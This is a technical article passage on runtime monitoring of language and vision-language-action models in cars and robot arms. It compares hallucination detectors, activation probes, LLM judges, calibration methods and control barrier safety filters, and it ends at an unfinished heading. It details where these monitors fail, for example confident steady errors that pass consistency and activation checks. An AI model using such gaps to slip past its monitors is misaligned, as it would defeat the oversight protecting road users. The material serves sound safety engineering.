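Measured drift is a better basis for the threshold than sensor noise alone. In *A Two-Level Stochastic Model for the Lateral Movement of Vehicles*, Neis and Beyerer (2024) used motorway recordings to build a model that generates artificial drift 10,000 times faster than real time. A developer could use it to count false alarms over thousands of simulated hours. However, their main example uses about 50 minutes of one person's driving, so it provides little evidence about rare movements. They also warn against simulators that keep every car in the middle of its lane, because a cut-in detector trained in one would treat every small deviation as a sign of a cut-in.

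The developer also has to choose what to measure the car's position from. *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation* (2022) points out that on a bend, a car ahead appears to be displaced sideways even if it stays in its lane. If the bend has a radius of 2,000 metres, a car 45 metres ahead appears displaced by half a metre, which is enough to trigger the original position test. Measuring from the lane markings avoids this, provided the camera can see them that far ahead.

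Regulators have already made some of these choices. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the system to avoid a collision with a car cutting in only if several conditions are met. One, in the copy published by Lexploria, is that the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a reference point. The regulation also contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, as benchmarks for judging which collisions are preventable. In one, the driver starts to perceive a cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, and can brake 1.15 seconds later. In the example, this driver would begin braking after about 2.5 seconds at the earliest, when the other car's side has been across the marking for 0.7 seconds.

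Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which human drivers had braked in time. The model with the 0.375-metre limit generally braked later than the humans did and crashed in three of them. The other model, which uses a graded measure of risk, braked substantially earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The results show how much the tolerance affects braking when real cars cut in, although these models are not anomaly detectors.

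### When the same motion has two explanations

Suppose the third car keeps its lane but moves 0.4 metres to the side over two seconds to leave more room for a lorry. If this movement has the same smooth shape as the lane change, the car's lateral speed reaches 0.3 metres per second after 0.7 seconds. The car has then moved 8 centimetres, the same as in the real lane change when the alarm sounds. A detector that uses only position and speed must therefore treat the two cases alike.

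The movements separate soon afterwards, because the lane change continues to gain speed. Half a second after the alarm, their lateral speeds differ by 0.34 metres per second, more than three times the sensor noise. But if the system waits until then, about 1.3 seconds will have passed since the lane change began, and the speed test will have lost most of its advantage over the original position test.

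Even a longer wait doesn't settle every case, because drivers sometimes abandon a lane change. The method in *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation* wrongly counted a manoeuvre as a valid lane change when the car turned back before reaching the centre of the new lane. A developer has to decide whether "will change lane" was correct in such a case. The forecast was useful to the rear car, which briefly needed the larger gap. Under the deadline used here, the forecast counts as correct only if the car's side crossed the marking.

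### A physical predictor in parallel

Yang and colleagues also recommend running a traditional predictor alongside the language model for redundancy. The traditional predictor can extrapolate the other car's motion many times a second and does not misread text, but a disagreement between the two does not show which one is wrong.

| Language model | Physical predictor | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
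| keeps its lane | stays in the lane | correct forecast, or a lane change that has not begun |
| keeps its lane | crosses the marking | wrong forecast, or drift within the lane |
| changes lane | stays in the lane | correct early forecast, or hallucination |
| changes lane | crosses the marking | correct forecast, or a sideways movement that soon ends |

The first row contains the dangerous error. If the language model misses the indicator flashing two seconds before the car moves, both predictors are wrong in the same way until the car moves, and the speed test only shortens the total delay from 3.4 to 2.8 seconds.

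Raising an alarm at every disagreement would penalise the language model in the third row for recognising an intention early, which is the main reason to install it. A developer can avoid this by raising the alarm only if the deadline passes without a lane change, which in the example is three seconds after the forecast. Alternatively, the controller can act on the more cautious forecast, widening the gap whenever either predictor forecasts a lane change. This makes disagreements safer but does not correct the error in the first row.

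A developer can also have the language model output numbers from the start. *GAPL* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1-nano to estimate the reward, crash risk, energy use and comfort of each possible driving action. A second network, trained on simulator runs, estimates the same four quantities, and its values correct the language model's estimates while a driving policy learns. This shows that a physical reference can give estimates in the same units as a language model. However, GAPL is a training method, and the paper does not test it as an alarm. The reference also inherits any errors in the simulator.

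### What physical checks achieve for a car's own sensors

Physical checks work much better when the monitor has a model of the vehicle's dynamics and access to its commands. *AVMON* (Abdo, Malek and colleagues, 2024) checks a vehicle's own sensors for false readings. A Kalman filter for nonlinear systems predicts the next readings, and an optimisation program tunes the filter's noise settings on recorded trips. A neural network then estimates the filter's remaining prediction error, for instance in sharp turns or wind. A change detector examines the history of the residuals left after this correction, so that a brief disturbance is less likely to cause an alarm.

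On a closed track, the filter alone had an average position error of 1.77 metres. Tuning reduced it to 1.06 metres, and the neural network reduced it to 0.16 metres. Smaller errors allow a tighter threshold. In tests with false GPS positions on a ground vehicle, AVMON detected offsets of less than a metre, whereas SAVIOR, an earlier monitor, detected only those above five metres. On a drone autopilot connected to a simulator, AVMON detected attacks on several sensors within 0.2 seconds on average. AVMON could detect nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, while SAVIOR's rate would have been above 30 per cent at the same sensitivity. The calculation took about 4 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle on the small test car.

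According to Abdo and colleagues, better prediction only slows an attacker who uses stealthy false data to push the vehicle off course, though the delay may give another sensor time to reveal the deviation. They also expect predictions to be less accurate in conditions missing from the training data.

The rear car can't repeat this performance for the third car, because it has no data on the other driver's steering. Abdo and colleagues list the sometimes irrational behaviour of drivers, pedestrians and cyclists among the things that are hard to model. Their neural network learns typical behaviour from recorded trips, which may also be a risk in a car that a language model drives. If the language model often made unnoticed mistakes on those trips, the network could learn to treat them as normal.

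### Asking neighbouring cars

Yang and colleagues also suggest that cars share their predictions by radio and form a local consensus about the same vehicle or scene, though they report no tests of the idea. A neighbouring car may see an indicator that a lorry hides from the rear car, so this check can provide evidence before the third car moves.

The bandwidth needed depends on what the cars send. If 20 cars each forecast the behaviour of ten others ten times a second, at 100 bytes per forecast, they transmit 1.6 megabits per second in total. Yang and colleagues also mention intermediate features, the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. If each forecast came with 4,096 such numbers of two bytes each, the total would rise to about 130 megabits per second. Cars can compare these features directly only if they run the same model or versions trained to match.

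The cars also have to agree on which vehicle a message describes. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves three metres in a tenth of a second, so the receiver has to correct the reported position for the time since it was measured. Waiting for several answers uses up part of the warning time that the cross-check was meant to gain.

Encryption and digital signatures can show who sent a forecast and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is correct. An attacker who controls one properly registered car can send false forecasts with valid signatures. The receiving car would also depend more heavily on a radio link that attackers could already use to mislead its language model.

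Agreement is strong evidence only if the cars make different mistakes. If three cars each choose the wrong lane in 2 per cent of cases, independently, a majority is wrong in only 0.12 per cent. If they run the same model and half of each car's errors occur in scenes that mislead all three, the majority is wrong in about 1 per cent of cases, nearly nine times as often. If they share all their errors, the vote is wrong as often as a single car, and the unanimous answer makes the mistake look more certain. This is similar to asking one model the same question several times, although neighbouring cars have different camera views.

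Cars from different manufacturers may use different models, but those models can come from the same supplier or learn from similar data, so their conclusions may not be independent. Cars can reduce this dependence by sending each other observations instead of conclusions. For example, the rear car can use a neighbour's report of "left indicator flashing" in its own forecast, and a simple image classifier can produce that report without a language model. The third car could also transmit the state of its own indicator, but this would give no warning if its driver changed lane without signalling.

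## Checking the language model itself

Neighbouring cars can help only when they are close enough to see the same scene. A developer can also make the car's own system look for signs of error. The system can repeat the question and compare the answers, examine the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, or have a second model judge the output. These checks work only if wrong outputs also differ from right ones in some way the system can detect.

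### Repeating the question

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can produce different answers. Resampling methods draw several answers and raise an alarm when they disagree. According to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026), SelfCheckGPT, a well-known method of this kind, assumes that models tend to state facts consistently across answers, while invented content varies.

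Suppose the third car's indicator is flashing, and the model wrongly answers "keeps its lane" with probability $q$ in each independent draw. All five draws give this answer with probability $q^5$. If $q$ is 0.6, that happens in 8 per cent of cases, so resampling usually reveals the uncertainty. If $q$ is 0.99, it happens in 95 per cent of cases, and the system would need 69 draws for an even chance of getting a different answer. A model that always picks the most probable word gives the same answer in every draw. Resampling also fails to detect a model that answers "going ahead" whatever its camera shows, as one version of LLaVA-1.5 did.

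Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. In the earlier example, the probability of a lane change was 87 per cent when the indicator was flashing. If a model predicted a lane change 87 per cent of the time, five draws would disagree about half the time. Resampling therefore measures the model's uncertainty, which can be justified.

In published tests, resampling a model's output to check it often does little better than guessing. SelfCheckGPT, tested on finding false sentences in biographies written by a language model, scored 0.82 for area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 0.73, because most of the sentences contained errors. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four resampling detectors on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated robot arm. On tasks the detectors had been set up for, their balanced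 accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was between 0.55 and 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Detectors that used only the probabilities OpenVLA assigned to its own output scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

### Erratic failures and steady ones

A vision-language-action model typically plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and then plans again. The old and new plans overlap, so a detector can compare them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses this overlap in a monitor called Sentinel. Sentinel samples many versions of both plans, and its consistency score, STAC, measures the statistical distance between the overlapping parts. A large distance indicates erratic behaviour.

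If a car plans its path for the next four seconds and replans every half second, successive plans overlap for 3.5 seconds. If a ghost object appears in one plan and vanishes in the next, the planned braking changes suddenly. But if the model misses the third car's indicator every time, its plans match and the score stays low.

Sentinel also includes a vision-language model that monitors the robot for progress on the task, to catch failures in which the robot moves smoothly but achieves nothing. Agia tested Sentinel on tasks such as closing a box in simulation and tucking in a real chair. Hallucinations can likewise come and go between outputs or persist for as long as the scene lasts. Agreement between successive plans is evidence only against hallucinations that come and go.

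Even for erratic behaviour, how well the consistency score works depends heavily on the model. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applied STAC to two vision-language-action models in LIBERO-Plus, a simulation that varies the scenes of standard robot tasks. STAC was the best of six detectors for X-VLA, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00, and the worst for $\pi_{0.5}$, with 0.45. This measure also depends on how often each model fails, but that wouldn't explain the difference in STAC's rank.

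The VLA-FAIL detector includes a version that needs less computation because it compares single plans instead of 32 samples. It divides the difference between successive plans by the size of the planned movement, because a centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. It then smooths the result by adding 90 per cent of the old score to 10 per cent of the new one at each step. Smoothing prevents an alarm when the robot changes its plan once for a good reason, but it also delays the response to a lasting disagreement. The score takes seven plans to reach half its final value, which would be 3.5 seconds in a car that replans twice a second.

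### Reading the activations

A steady error may still be detectable in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A probe is a small model that uses these activations to predict something, such as whether the robot will fail. Developers record activations during runs with known outcomes, fit the probe to some of the runs, and use others to set its alarm threshold, often with conformal calibration.

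VLA-FAIL doesn't need any failed runs for this. It takes the activations $f$ just before the last layer and compares them with their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in the model's training data:

$$(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

This distance has the same form as the chi-square test, but it uses an average over past data instead of a prediction from physical equations, which makes it a distribution detector for the model's internal state. $\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA start each plan from random noise, which would also change the activations, so VLA-FAIL uses the same noise every time it computes them. It raises an alarm if either the distance or the disagreement between successive plans crosses its threshold.

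Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per model and task. The area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. Combining the disagreement between plans with the activation distance made the detector more dependable across tasks but did not improve it on every one. When $\pi_{0.5}$ performed the kitchen task, the area was 0.99 with plan disagreement alone and 0.74 with both scores. VLA-FAIL added 1 to 3 milliseconds to a planning step of about 80 to 140 milliseconds.

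The VLA-FAIL paper acknowledges that its method can miss failures in which both activations and actions look consistent, such as confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. It could also miss a confident but wrong prediction of "keeps its lane" on an ordinary stretch of motorway, because the scene resembles the training data and every new plan matches the last.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, look for a different trace. Their probe estimates how much of a task remains. They train it on successful runs only, where the correct answer follows from the clock: a quarter of the way through, 75 per cent remains. During operation, the monitor computes

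$$s(t) = \hat{\zeta}(t) - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

where $\hat{\zeta}$ is the estimated remaining share of the task and $\mu_T$ is the average duration of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average and the probe estimates after 15 seconds that 60 per cent remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 simulated runs with $\pi_{0.5}$ and tested it on 600 others, half of them failures. When a failed run and a successful run were picked at random, the failed run had the higher peak score 91 per cent of the time. For individual moments instead of whole runs, the figure was 79 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the monitor caught 19 per cent of the failures by the halfway point of the run and 64 per cent by the end.

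Part of this success may come from elapsed time alone. After 20 seconds, the expected remaining share in the example falls below zero and keeps falling, so the score rises in any run that takes too long. A run counts as failed if it doesn't succeed before a time limit, so a timer would also detect some of the failures.

The results on a real robot arm are less clear. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 for individual moments, the highest among the detectors they compared, but the mean of their six task scores is 0.72. The same mean is 0.76 for an earlier density-based detector that uses the same activations. The probe scored 0.87 for stacking blocks but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that a few spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the activations much, which would leave the probe little to detect.

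### Training a probe on failures

A probe can learn what precedes a failure if failed runs are available. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a probe trained only on the part of each failed run before the mistake. Later activations would teach it to recognise failures that have already happened, such as a dropped object. Google's Gemini marked the moment and type of each failure from video, for about one cent per failed run. The dataset contains 3,180 runs across 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones.

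Most calibration methods limit only false alarms. VLA-TuG's calibration searches for a threshold that meets two targets with 90 per cent confidence: a maximum share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, and a minimum share of failures flagged before they happen. If no threshold meets both, it returns none, so the developer learns before deployment that the probe isn't good enough.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated this calibration for 14 different divisions of the simulated data. The procedure returned no threshold for four to seven of the divisions, depending on the target. When it did return one, both limits always held on new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86 per cent of cases, and the minimum for early detection held in 57 to 90 per cent. Each percentage is based on only seven to ten cases, and the researchers treat them as trends.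 Still, the theory predicts this drop, because runs of a new task are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

An older calibration method stayed within its false-alarm limit in at most 21 per cent of cases on unfamiliar tasks, so calibrating for both targets helped. But the probe was also weaker on unfamiliar tasks. For the real robot arm, Podolinsky and colleagues averaged the share of failures caught early over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent, and found 48 per cent on familiar tasks and 26 per cent on unfamiliar ones. A detector that flagged runs at random from the start would reach 20 per cent.

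Developers don't always need to label when a failure begins. Park and colleagues trained their detector, Hide-and-Seek, using only whether each run succeeded or failed. The training pushes the detector's highest score in a failed run above its highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. This teaches the detector roughly when a failure begins.

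### From robot arms to vehicles

Nearly all this evidence comes from robot arms. The methods could transfer to a vehicle, because a driving model also has activations and overlapping plans, but the error rates and guarantees probably won't.

A robot arm can fail thousands of times without serious consequences. OpenVLA failed in 49 per cent of the runs that Park and colleagues used, so they had plenty of failures to learn from. Nobody can collect thousands of motorway crashes, so a vehicle developer has to rely on simulated failures or near misses. Moving from a simulator to a road is a larger change than moving from one simulated task to another, and many of VLA-TuG's limits stopped working after even that smaller change.

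Failures are also much rarer on the road, so most alarms can be false there. VLA-TuG's two limits at least put a floor under the share of justified alarms. If a share $\pi$ of all runs fail, the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of them, and at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs trigger an alarm, that floor is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

With $\beta$ = 0.8 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, at least 89 per cent of alarms are justified if half the runs fail. If one run in 1,000 fails, the guaranteed share is only 0.8 per cent.

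Progress is also harder to define on the road. Picking up a block has a clear end, but following a car does not, and a car in a traffic jam falls behind schedule without any error. A progress probe would suit manoeuvres with a clear goal, such as parking. It would help little with the forecast about the third car, which can be wrong while the rear car makes perfect progress.

### A residual test on text

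Activations are unavailable when a supplier provides only the model's answers. For this case, Wilson and Akrout propose a test that resembles the residual detector. An embedding model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector $y_k$. These vectors trace a path as the answer continues, much as a plant's state does over time.

They fit two linear models to such paths, one from factual texts and one from hallucinated texts. To capture some nonlinear behaviour, they add products of the most important vector components to the inputs. Each model predicts the next vector from the current one, and the difference between prediction and actual vector is a residual. The detector adds up the squared residuals over the whole answer and compares the two models:

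$$\Delta = \Bigl(\sum_k \lVert y_{k+1} - \hat{y}^{\,\text{hall}}_{k+1}\rVert^2\Bigr)^{1/2} - \Bigl(\sum_k \lVert y_{k+1} - \hat{y}^{\,\text{fact}}_{k+1}\rVert^2\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

If the hallucination model predicts the text better, its residuals are smaller and $\Delta$ is low. The detector then classifies the answer as a hallucination.

Comparing two models brings back the residual test, but without the physics that made it reliable. No physical law determines which word follows another, so both models depend on texts that people have labelled. The comparison is similar to the density ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommend.

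The results depend strongly on those examples. The detector's balanced accuracy was between 80 and 99 per cent on summaries from the HaluEval dataset, depending on the embedding model, but only between 64 and 69 per cent on two other datasets. With Llama-3 embeddings, it was 99 per cent on HaluEval and at most 68 per cent on the other two. This suggests that factual and hallucinated texts in HaluEval also differ in something easier to detect than truth, perhaps their style. Wilson and Akrout chose the threshold that gave the best value of each reported measure, so a threshold fixed in advance could do worse.

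The detector also works less well on short answers. With the smallest embedding model, accuracy on HaluEval rose from 80 per cent for all texts to 92 per cent for those with at least 150 tokens. A forecast such as "keeps its lane" has only a few tokens, so the detector has hardly any steps to predict. It might work better on a driving model's written reasons, but the experiments tested it only on text datasets, not in a control loop.

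### A second model as judge

A second model acting as a judge can check whether an answer fits the scene, so it could in principle catch an error that the first model repeats every time, but it also adds errors of its own.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 12 real scenes that had caused automated vehicles to fail, such as a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. An object detector turned each image into a short text, which each model classified as normal or anomalous, with a stated confidence. All four models classified every scene as anomalous, but their stated confidence differed by 67 to 85 percentage points in six of the 12. For a truck with printed stop signs, one model's confidence was 95 per cent and another's was 14. For a police officer directing traffic, two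 models gave more than 80 per cent and two gave 10 or less.

With an alarm threshold of 50 per cent, the choice of judge would therefore decide whether the car reacted to the officer. Even the unanimous "anomaly" verdict is weak evidence, because the test contained no normal scenes, and a program that always printed "anomaly" would have done as well. The object detector's list of search phrases also included descriptions of the 12 anomalies, which made them easier to detect. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may agree more closely.

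*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with both safe and unsafe cases. Its monitor draws the car's planned path into the camera image and asks a vision-language model whether the path is safe. This checks the command itself, which cancels out of an ordinary residual. The test used the CARLA driving simulator and counted a path as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

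At first, the judge Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6 per cent of the unsafe cases, and the judge Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged only 39.1 per cent. Marques and colleagues then trained a probe on each judge's activations, using labelled collisions, and calibrated separate thresholds for safe and unsafe cases. The thresholds also vary with the scene, because calibration cases that resemble the current image are given more weight.

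| Judge | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, direct answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The calibrated judges came close to their target of 90 per cent, but only about a quarter of their alarms were justified. About one test case in six was unsafe. Unsafe cases would be rarer on a real road, so the share of justified alarms would be far smaller.

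The probe was essential to the result. When Marques and colleagues calibrated the probability of the judge's answer instead, the monitor flagged more than 95 per cent of the safe cases. The activations evidently contained information about collisions that the answer did not reflect. The test scenarios were new, but they belonged to the same three families as the calibration data: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well the monitor would detect other kinds of danger.

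Judges are also slow. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison, Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates a robot's progress from images, took 0.55 seconds per decision. A car at 30 metres per second covers more than 16 metres in that time. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore split the work between two models in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. A small language model, running 20 times a second, turns each observation into a vector and compares it with stored vectors from normal operation. A larger model runs only if none of these is similar, and it assesses whether the situation is dangerous.

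This arrangement could handle the ambulance scene described earlier, which the quick comparison would flag as unfamiliar and the larger model could recognise as harmless. But an ordinary scene with a wrong forecast never reaches the larger model. The quick comparison was 357 times as fast as a query to GPT-4 over the internet. If the comparison used its full 50 milliseconds, the query took about 18 seconds, long enough for the car to travel half a kilometre.

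A judge can also share the driving model's mistakes, just as neighbouring cars can. Giving it a different camera view or the radar readings would help more than buying it from a different supplier.

### What each check needs

| Check | Access to the driving or robot model | Labelled failures | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling (STAC) | repeated outputs | no | 21 ms in one test; too slow for real time with 32 samples in another |
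| VLA-FAIL | activations, plans and training data | no | 1–3 ms extra |
| Progress Probes | activations | no | 0.026 ms |
| VLA-TuG | activations | yes, with the moment of failure | 0.12 ms |
| Dynamical models of text | text of the answer | yes, hallucinated texts | one pass through an embedding model |
| Calibrated judge in CARLA | planned path only, but the judge's own activations | yes, collisions | one pass through a model with 8 billion parameters |

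The times come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful. STAC's two entries come from Podolinsky and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues, and most of the difference between them is probably due to how long each model takes to generate another plan.

For a carmaker that buys its language model from a supplier, access may matter more than speed. If the contract covers only the model's outputs, the carmaker cannot use the activation probes. Even with full access, VLA-FAIL needs the data the supplier used to train the model for its final task. After an update to the model, the developer has to refit the probe as well as its threshold. VLA-TuG trains in about seven seconds, but someone first has to record enough new runs, including failures, with the updated model.

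## Keeping the system safe when no alarm sounds

Even the best of these checks misses some wrong outputs, so the system also has to stay safe while it acts on one. Control engineers have methods for tolerating errors they can't remove, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise, but researchers disagree about whether these methods also work for hallucinations.

### The stability template

Du and Chan treat a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size. In their survey, the language model sets a parameter $\theta$ for a conventional controller, for instance a target speed. The parameter differs from its ideal value $\theta^*$ by an error $\delta$:

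$$\theta = \theta^* + \delta, \qquad P(\lVert\delta\rVert > \varepsilon) \le \beta(\varepsilon)$$

The function $\beta(\varepsilon)$ is an upper bound on how often errors larger than $\varepsilon$ occur. For target speeds, $\beta(5) = 0.01$ means that at most one in a hundred is off by more than 5 metres per second.

An error $\delta$ in the parameter causes an error in the controller's command. If the control law is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, the command error is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. If the plant is also input-to-state stable under this controller, a limited disturbance of the command causes only a limited deviation of the state. The plant then stays near its ideal behaviour, within a distance that grows with the size of the model's errors and the time between its updates.

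This reasoning works for small numerical errors. If the ideal gap is 45 metres and the model sets 43, the car settles two metres too close, and the safety margin absorbs the difference. Du and Chan call their result a "design template, not a theorem", because every system needs its own proof that the assumptions hold.

Traditional robust control assumes that disturbances are continuous and bounded. Yang and colleagues doubt that language models' errors fit these assumptions, because they consider failures such as missing a critical obstacle entirely to be discrete and unpredictable. They conclude that designers must plan for predictions that are completely wrong.

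The two positions differ less than they seem to. Later in their survey, Du and Chan concede that hallucination is "not yet a bounded disturbance", and one of their tables lists it as an unbounded error. A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so we can't infer $\beta$ from its output probabilities. Du and Chan consider finding a bound the field's most important open problem, but a bound alone may not keep a car safe.

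### A bounded error that ends in a collision

Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stopped car in its lane. The right target speed is 0, but the language model outputs 25. A conventional controller commands an acceleration of 0.4 times the difference between the target and the actual speed.

This error is bounded, because $\delta$ can't exceed 36 if the software accepts only targets between 0 and 36 metres per second. Here it is 25. The control law is Lipschitz continuous with $L = 0.4$, so the command is off by 10 metres per second squared. The speed is also stable, because it stays at exactly 25 metres per second. All the assumptions hold for the speed, but the car still hits the stopped one at 90 km/h.

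Whether the car collides depends on distance, which the bound on speed doesn't limit. A constant speed error of 1 metre per second produces a distance error of 10 metres after ten seconds, and the error keeps growing. A developer could have the model set the desired gap instead, since a wrong gap causes a limited error in distance. That doesn't help if the model overlooks the stopped car and sets the gap to a different vehicle further ahead.

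The error probabilities don't help much either. Suppose the model makes this mistake, an error of 25 metres per second, in one decision out of 1,000 and is otherwise accurate to within 1 metre per second. Errors above 5 metres per second are then as common as errors above 20, so designing the controller to tolerate larger errors doesn't make it safer until it can tolerate 25. The average error rate can also be low when the model often misses a rare hazard. If a stopped car appears in one decision out of 10,000 and the model misses half of them, the overall error rate is only 1 in 20,000.

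The Lipschitz condition fails when the model chooses between modes, because a change from "follow" to "stop" makes the command jump. Du and Chan include modes among the parameters the model may set, but acknowledge that stability across such switches remains largely unanalysed. The template therefore suits numerical settings whose largest possible error still leaves a safe margin. A model that can overlook a stopped car needs safeguards that work even when its output is completely wrong.

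### Limits on what the model may set

A fixed range is the simplest limit, but it doesn't catch this error, because 25 metres per second is an ordinary speed. A limit on how fast the target may change doesn't catch it either, because the wrong output leaves the target unchanged. This second limit can even make a correct output less effective. If the target may change by at most 2 metres per second every half second, the car slows at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It then needs 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, compared with 52 metres if it could slow at 6 metres per second squared.

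A one-way limit works better here. The model may lower the target speed a conventional controller has computed, but never raise it. If the conventional controller detects the stopped car and sets 0, the model's 25 has no effect. The model can still brake for objects that don't exist, and it can't correct the conventional controller when that controller brakes for a harmless plastic bag.

Developers also need to limit how long the controller uses a setting. In Du and Chan's model, the controller keeps the last value when a request to the language model fails. A target of 25 that was correct ten seconds ago can then cause the same collision without any hallucination. Cui and colleagues note in their survey of driving systems that language models typically need seconds to process text. The car covers 50 metres in two seconds, so even a correct answer can come too late.

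Whether 25 metres per second is safe depends on the free distance ahead. If the brakes respond after half a second and then slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

$$25 \times 0.5 + \frac{25^2}{2 \times 6} = 12.5 + 52.1 \approx 65\ \text{m}$$

This formula can set a speed limit. If fog reduces the sensors' range to 40 metres, the car can stop in time from at most about 19 metres per second. A limit that a computer continuously updates from the measured range already does much of what a safety filter does.

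### A safety filter needs its own view of the road

A safety filter changes a proposed action as little as possible so that stated safety constraints hold. Du and Chan describe a common design, the control barrier function. The developer defines a margin $h$ that is positive in safe states. Here it can be the distance $d$ to the stopped car minus the stopping distance at the current speed $v$:

$$h = d - 0.5\,v - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

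At each step, the filter chooses the acceleration $u$ closest to the proposed one that satisfies $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$. The margin may then shrink only slowly when it is small, and it never falls below zero. Since the distance shrinks at the rate $v$, the condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{\gamma h - v}{0.5 + v/6}$$

The table shows the limit at 25 metres per second with $\gamma$ = 1 per second.

| Distance to the stopped car | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
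|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 55 m | 6.5 m/s² |
| 100 m | 35 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 80 m | 15 m | −2.1 m/s² |
| 65 m | 0.4 m | −5.3 m/s² |

The car requests zero acceleration to hold its wrong target speed. The filter allows this until the distance falls to about 90 metres, then brakes harder and harder. The formula treats the brake delay as extra distance, and a real design would add a few metres so that the cars don't end up bumper to bumper.

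The margin is reliable only if $d$ is accurate. Suppose the stopped car is 80 metres away, but the filter takes $d$ from the language model's description, which gives 200 metres of clear road. The filter correctly calculates a margin of 135 metres from that figure and approves the request for zero acceleration. The vehicle hits the stopped car 3.2 seconds later.

In the systems Cui and colleagues describe, a separate module detects other vehicles, and software turns its output into sentences such as "A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead". A filter can read the module's numbers before the software turns them into sentences. This protects the filter from the language model's mistakes, but not from the detection module's.

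| Source of the distance | Language model overlooks the stopped car | Detection module overlooks the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's description | collision | collision |
| Detection module that also informs the model | filter brakes | collision |
| Separate radar that detects the car | filter brakes | filter brakes |

The last row requires a radar that can detect stationary cars. If its software discards stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs, the filter won't detect this car either.

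The assumed braking power must also come from a trustworthy source. In the earlier example, the tyres could deliver a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. If the model's output wrongly describes the road as dry and the filter relies on it, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 52 metres when the true distance is 75. A car that starts braking at 52 metres would still be travelling at about 55 km/h when it reached the obstacle.

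Robot experiments also suggest that a filter's protection depends on how accurately it represents the scene. *VLSA* (2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$. The share of runs without a collision rose from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when the robot arm could only change position, and from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent with its full range of movements. The paper reports that the filter met its mathematical condition at every time step, so the remaining collisions probably involved something the condition described wrongly or left out.

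*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that follow safety instructions given in words. The filters reduced collisions both when given the exact positions of obstacles and when working from images and language. But with images and language, collision rates remained high on the grabbing and wiping tasks.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the robot model's own attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its output, to identify the object the robot should touch. An object tracker and a barrier filter keep the arm away from everything else. This avoids the need for a second vision-language model, but if the robot model attends to the wrong object, the filter could treat an obstacle as the target and allow contact.

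A filter can prevent a collision without correcting the model's decision. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such safeguards deal with collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. These safeguards may allow every step of a route that enters a restricted area or leaves too little energy to finish the journey. An always-on filter can also reduce performance, a reduction that Bahi and Masrur measured on their simulated power feeder.

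A developer who adds a filter to an existing car must also connect the residual detector's observer to the filtered command, because otherwise each correction would look like an actuator fault. The developer should also record the difference between the proposed and filtered commands. In the example, this difference reaches 2.1 metres per second squared at 80 metres and provides a warning that the ordinary residual cannot.

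### A conventional controller to fall back on

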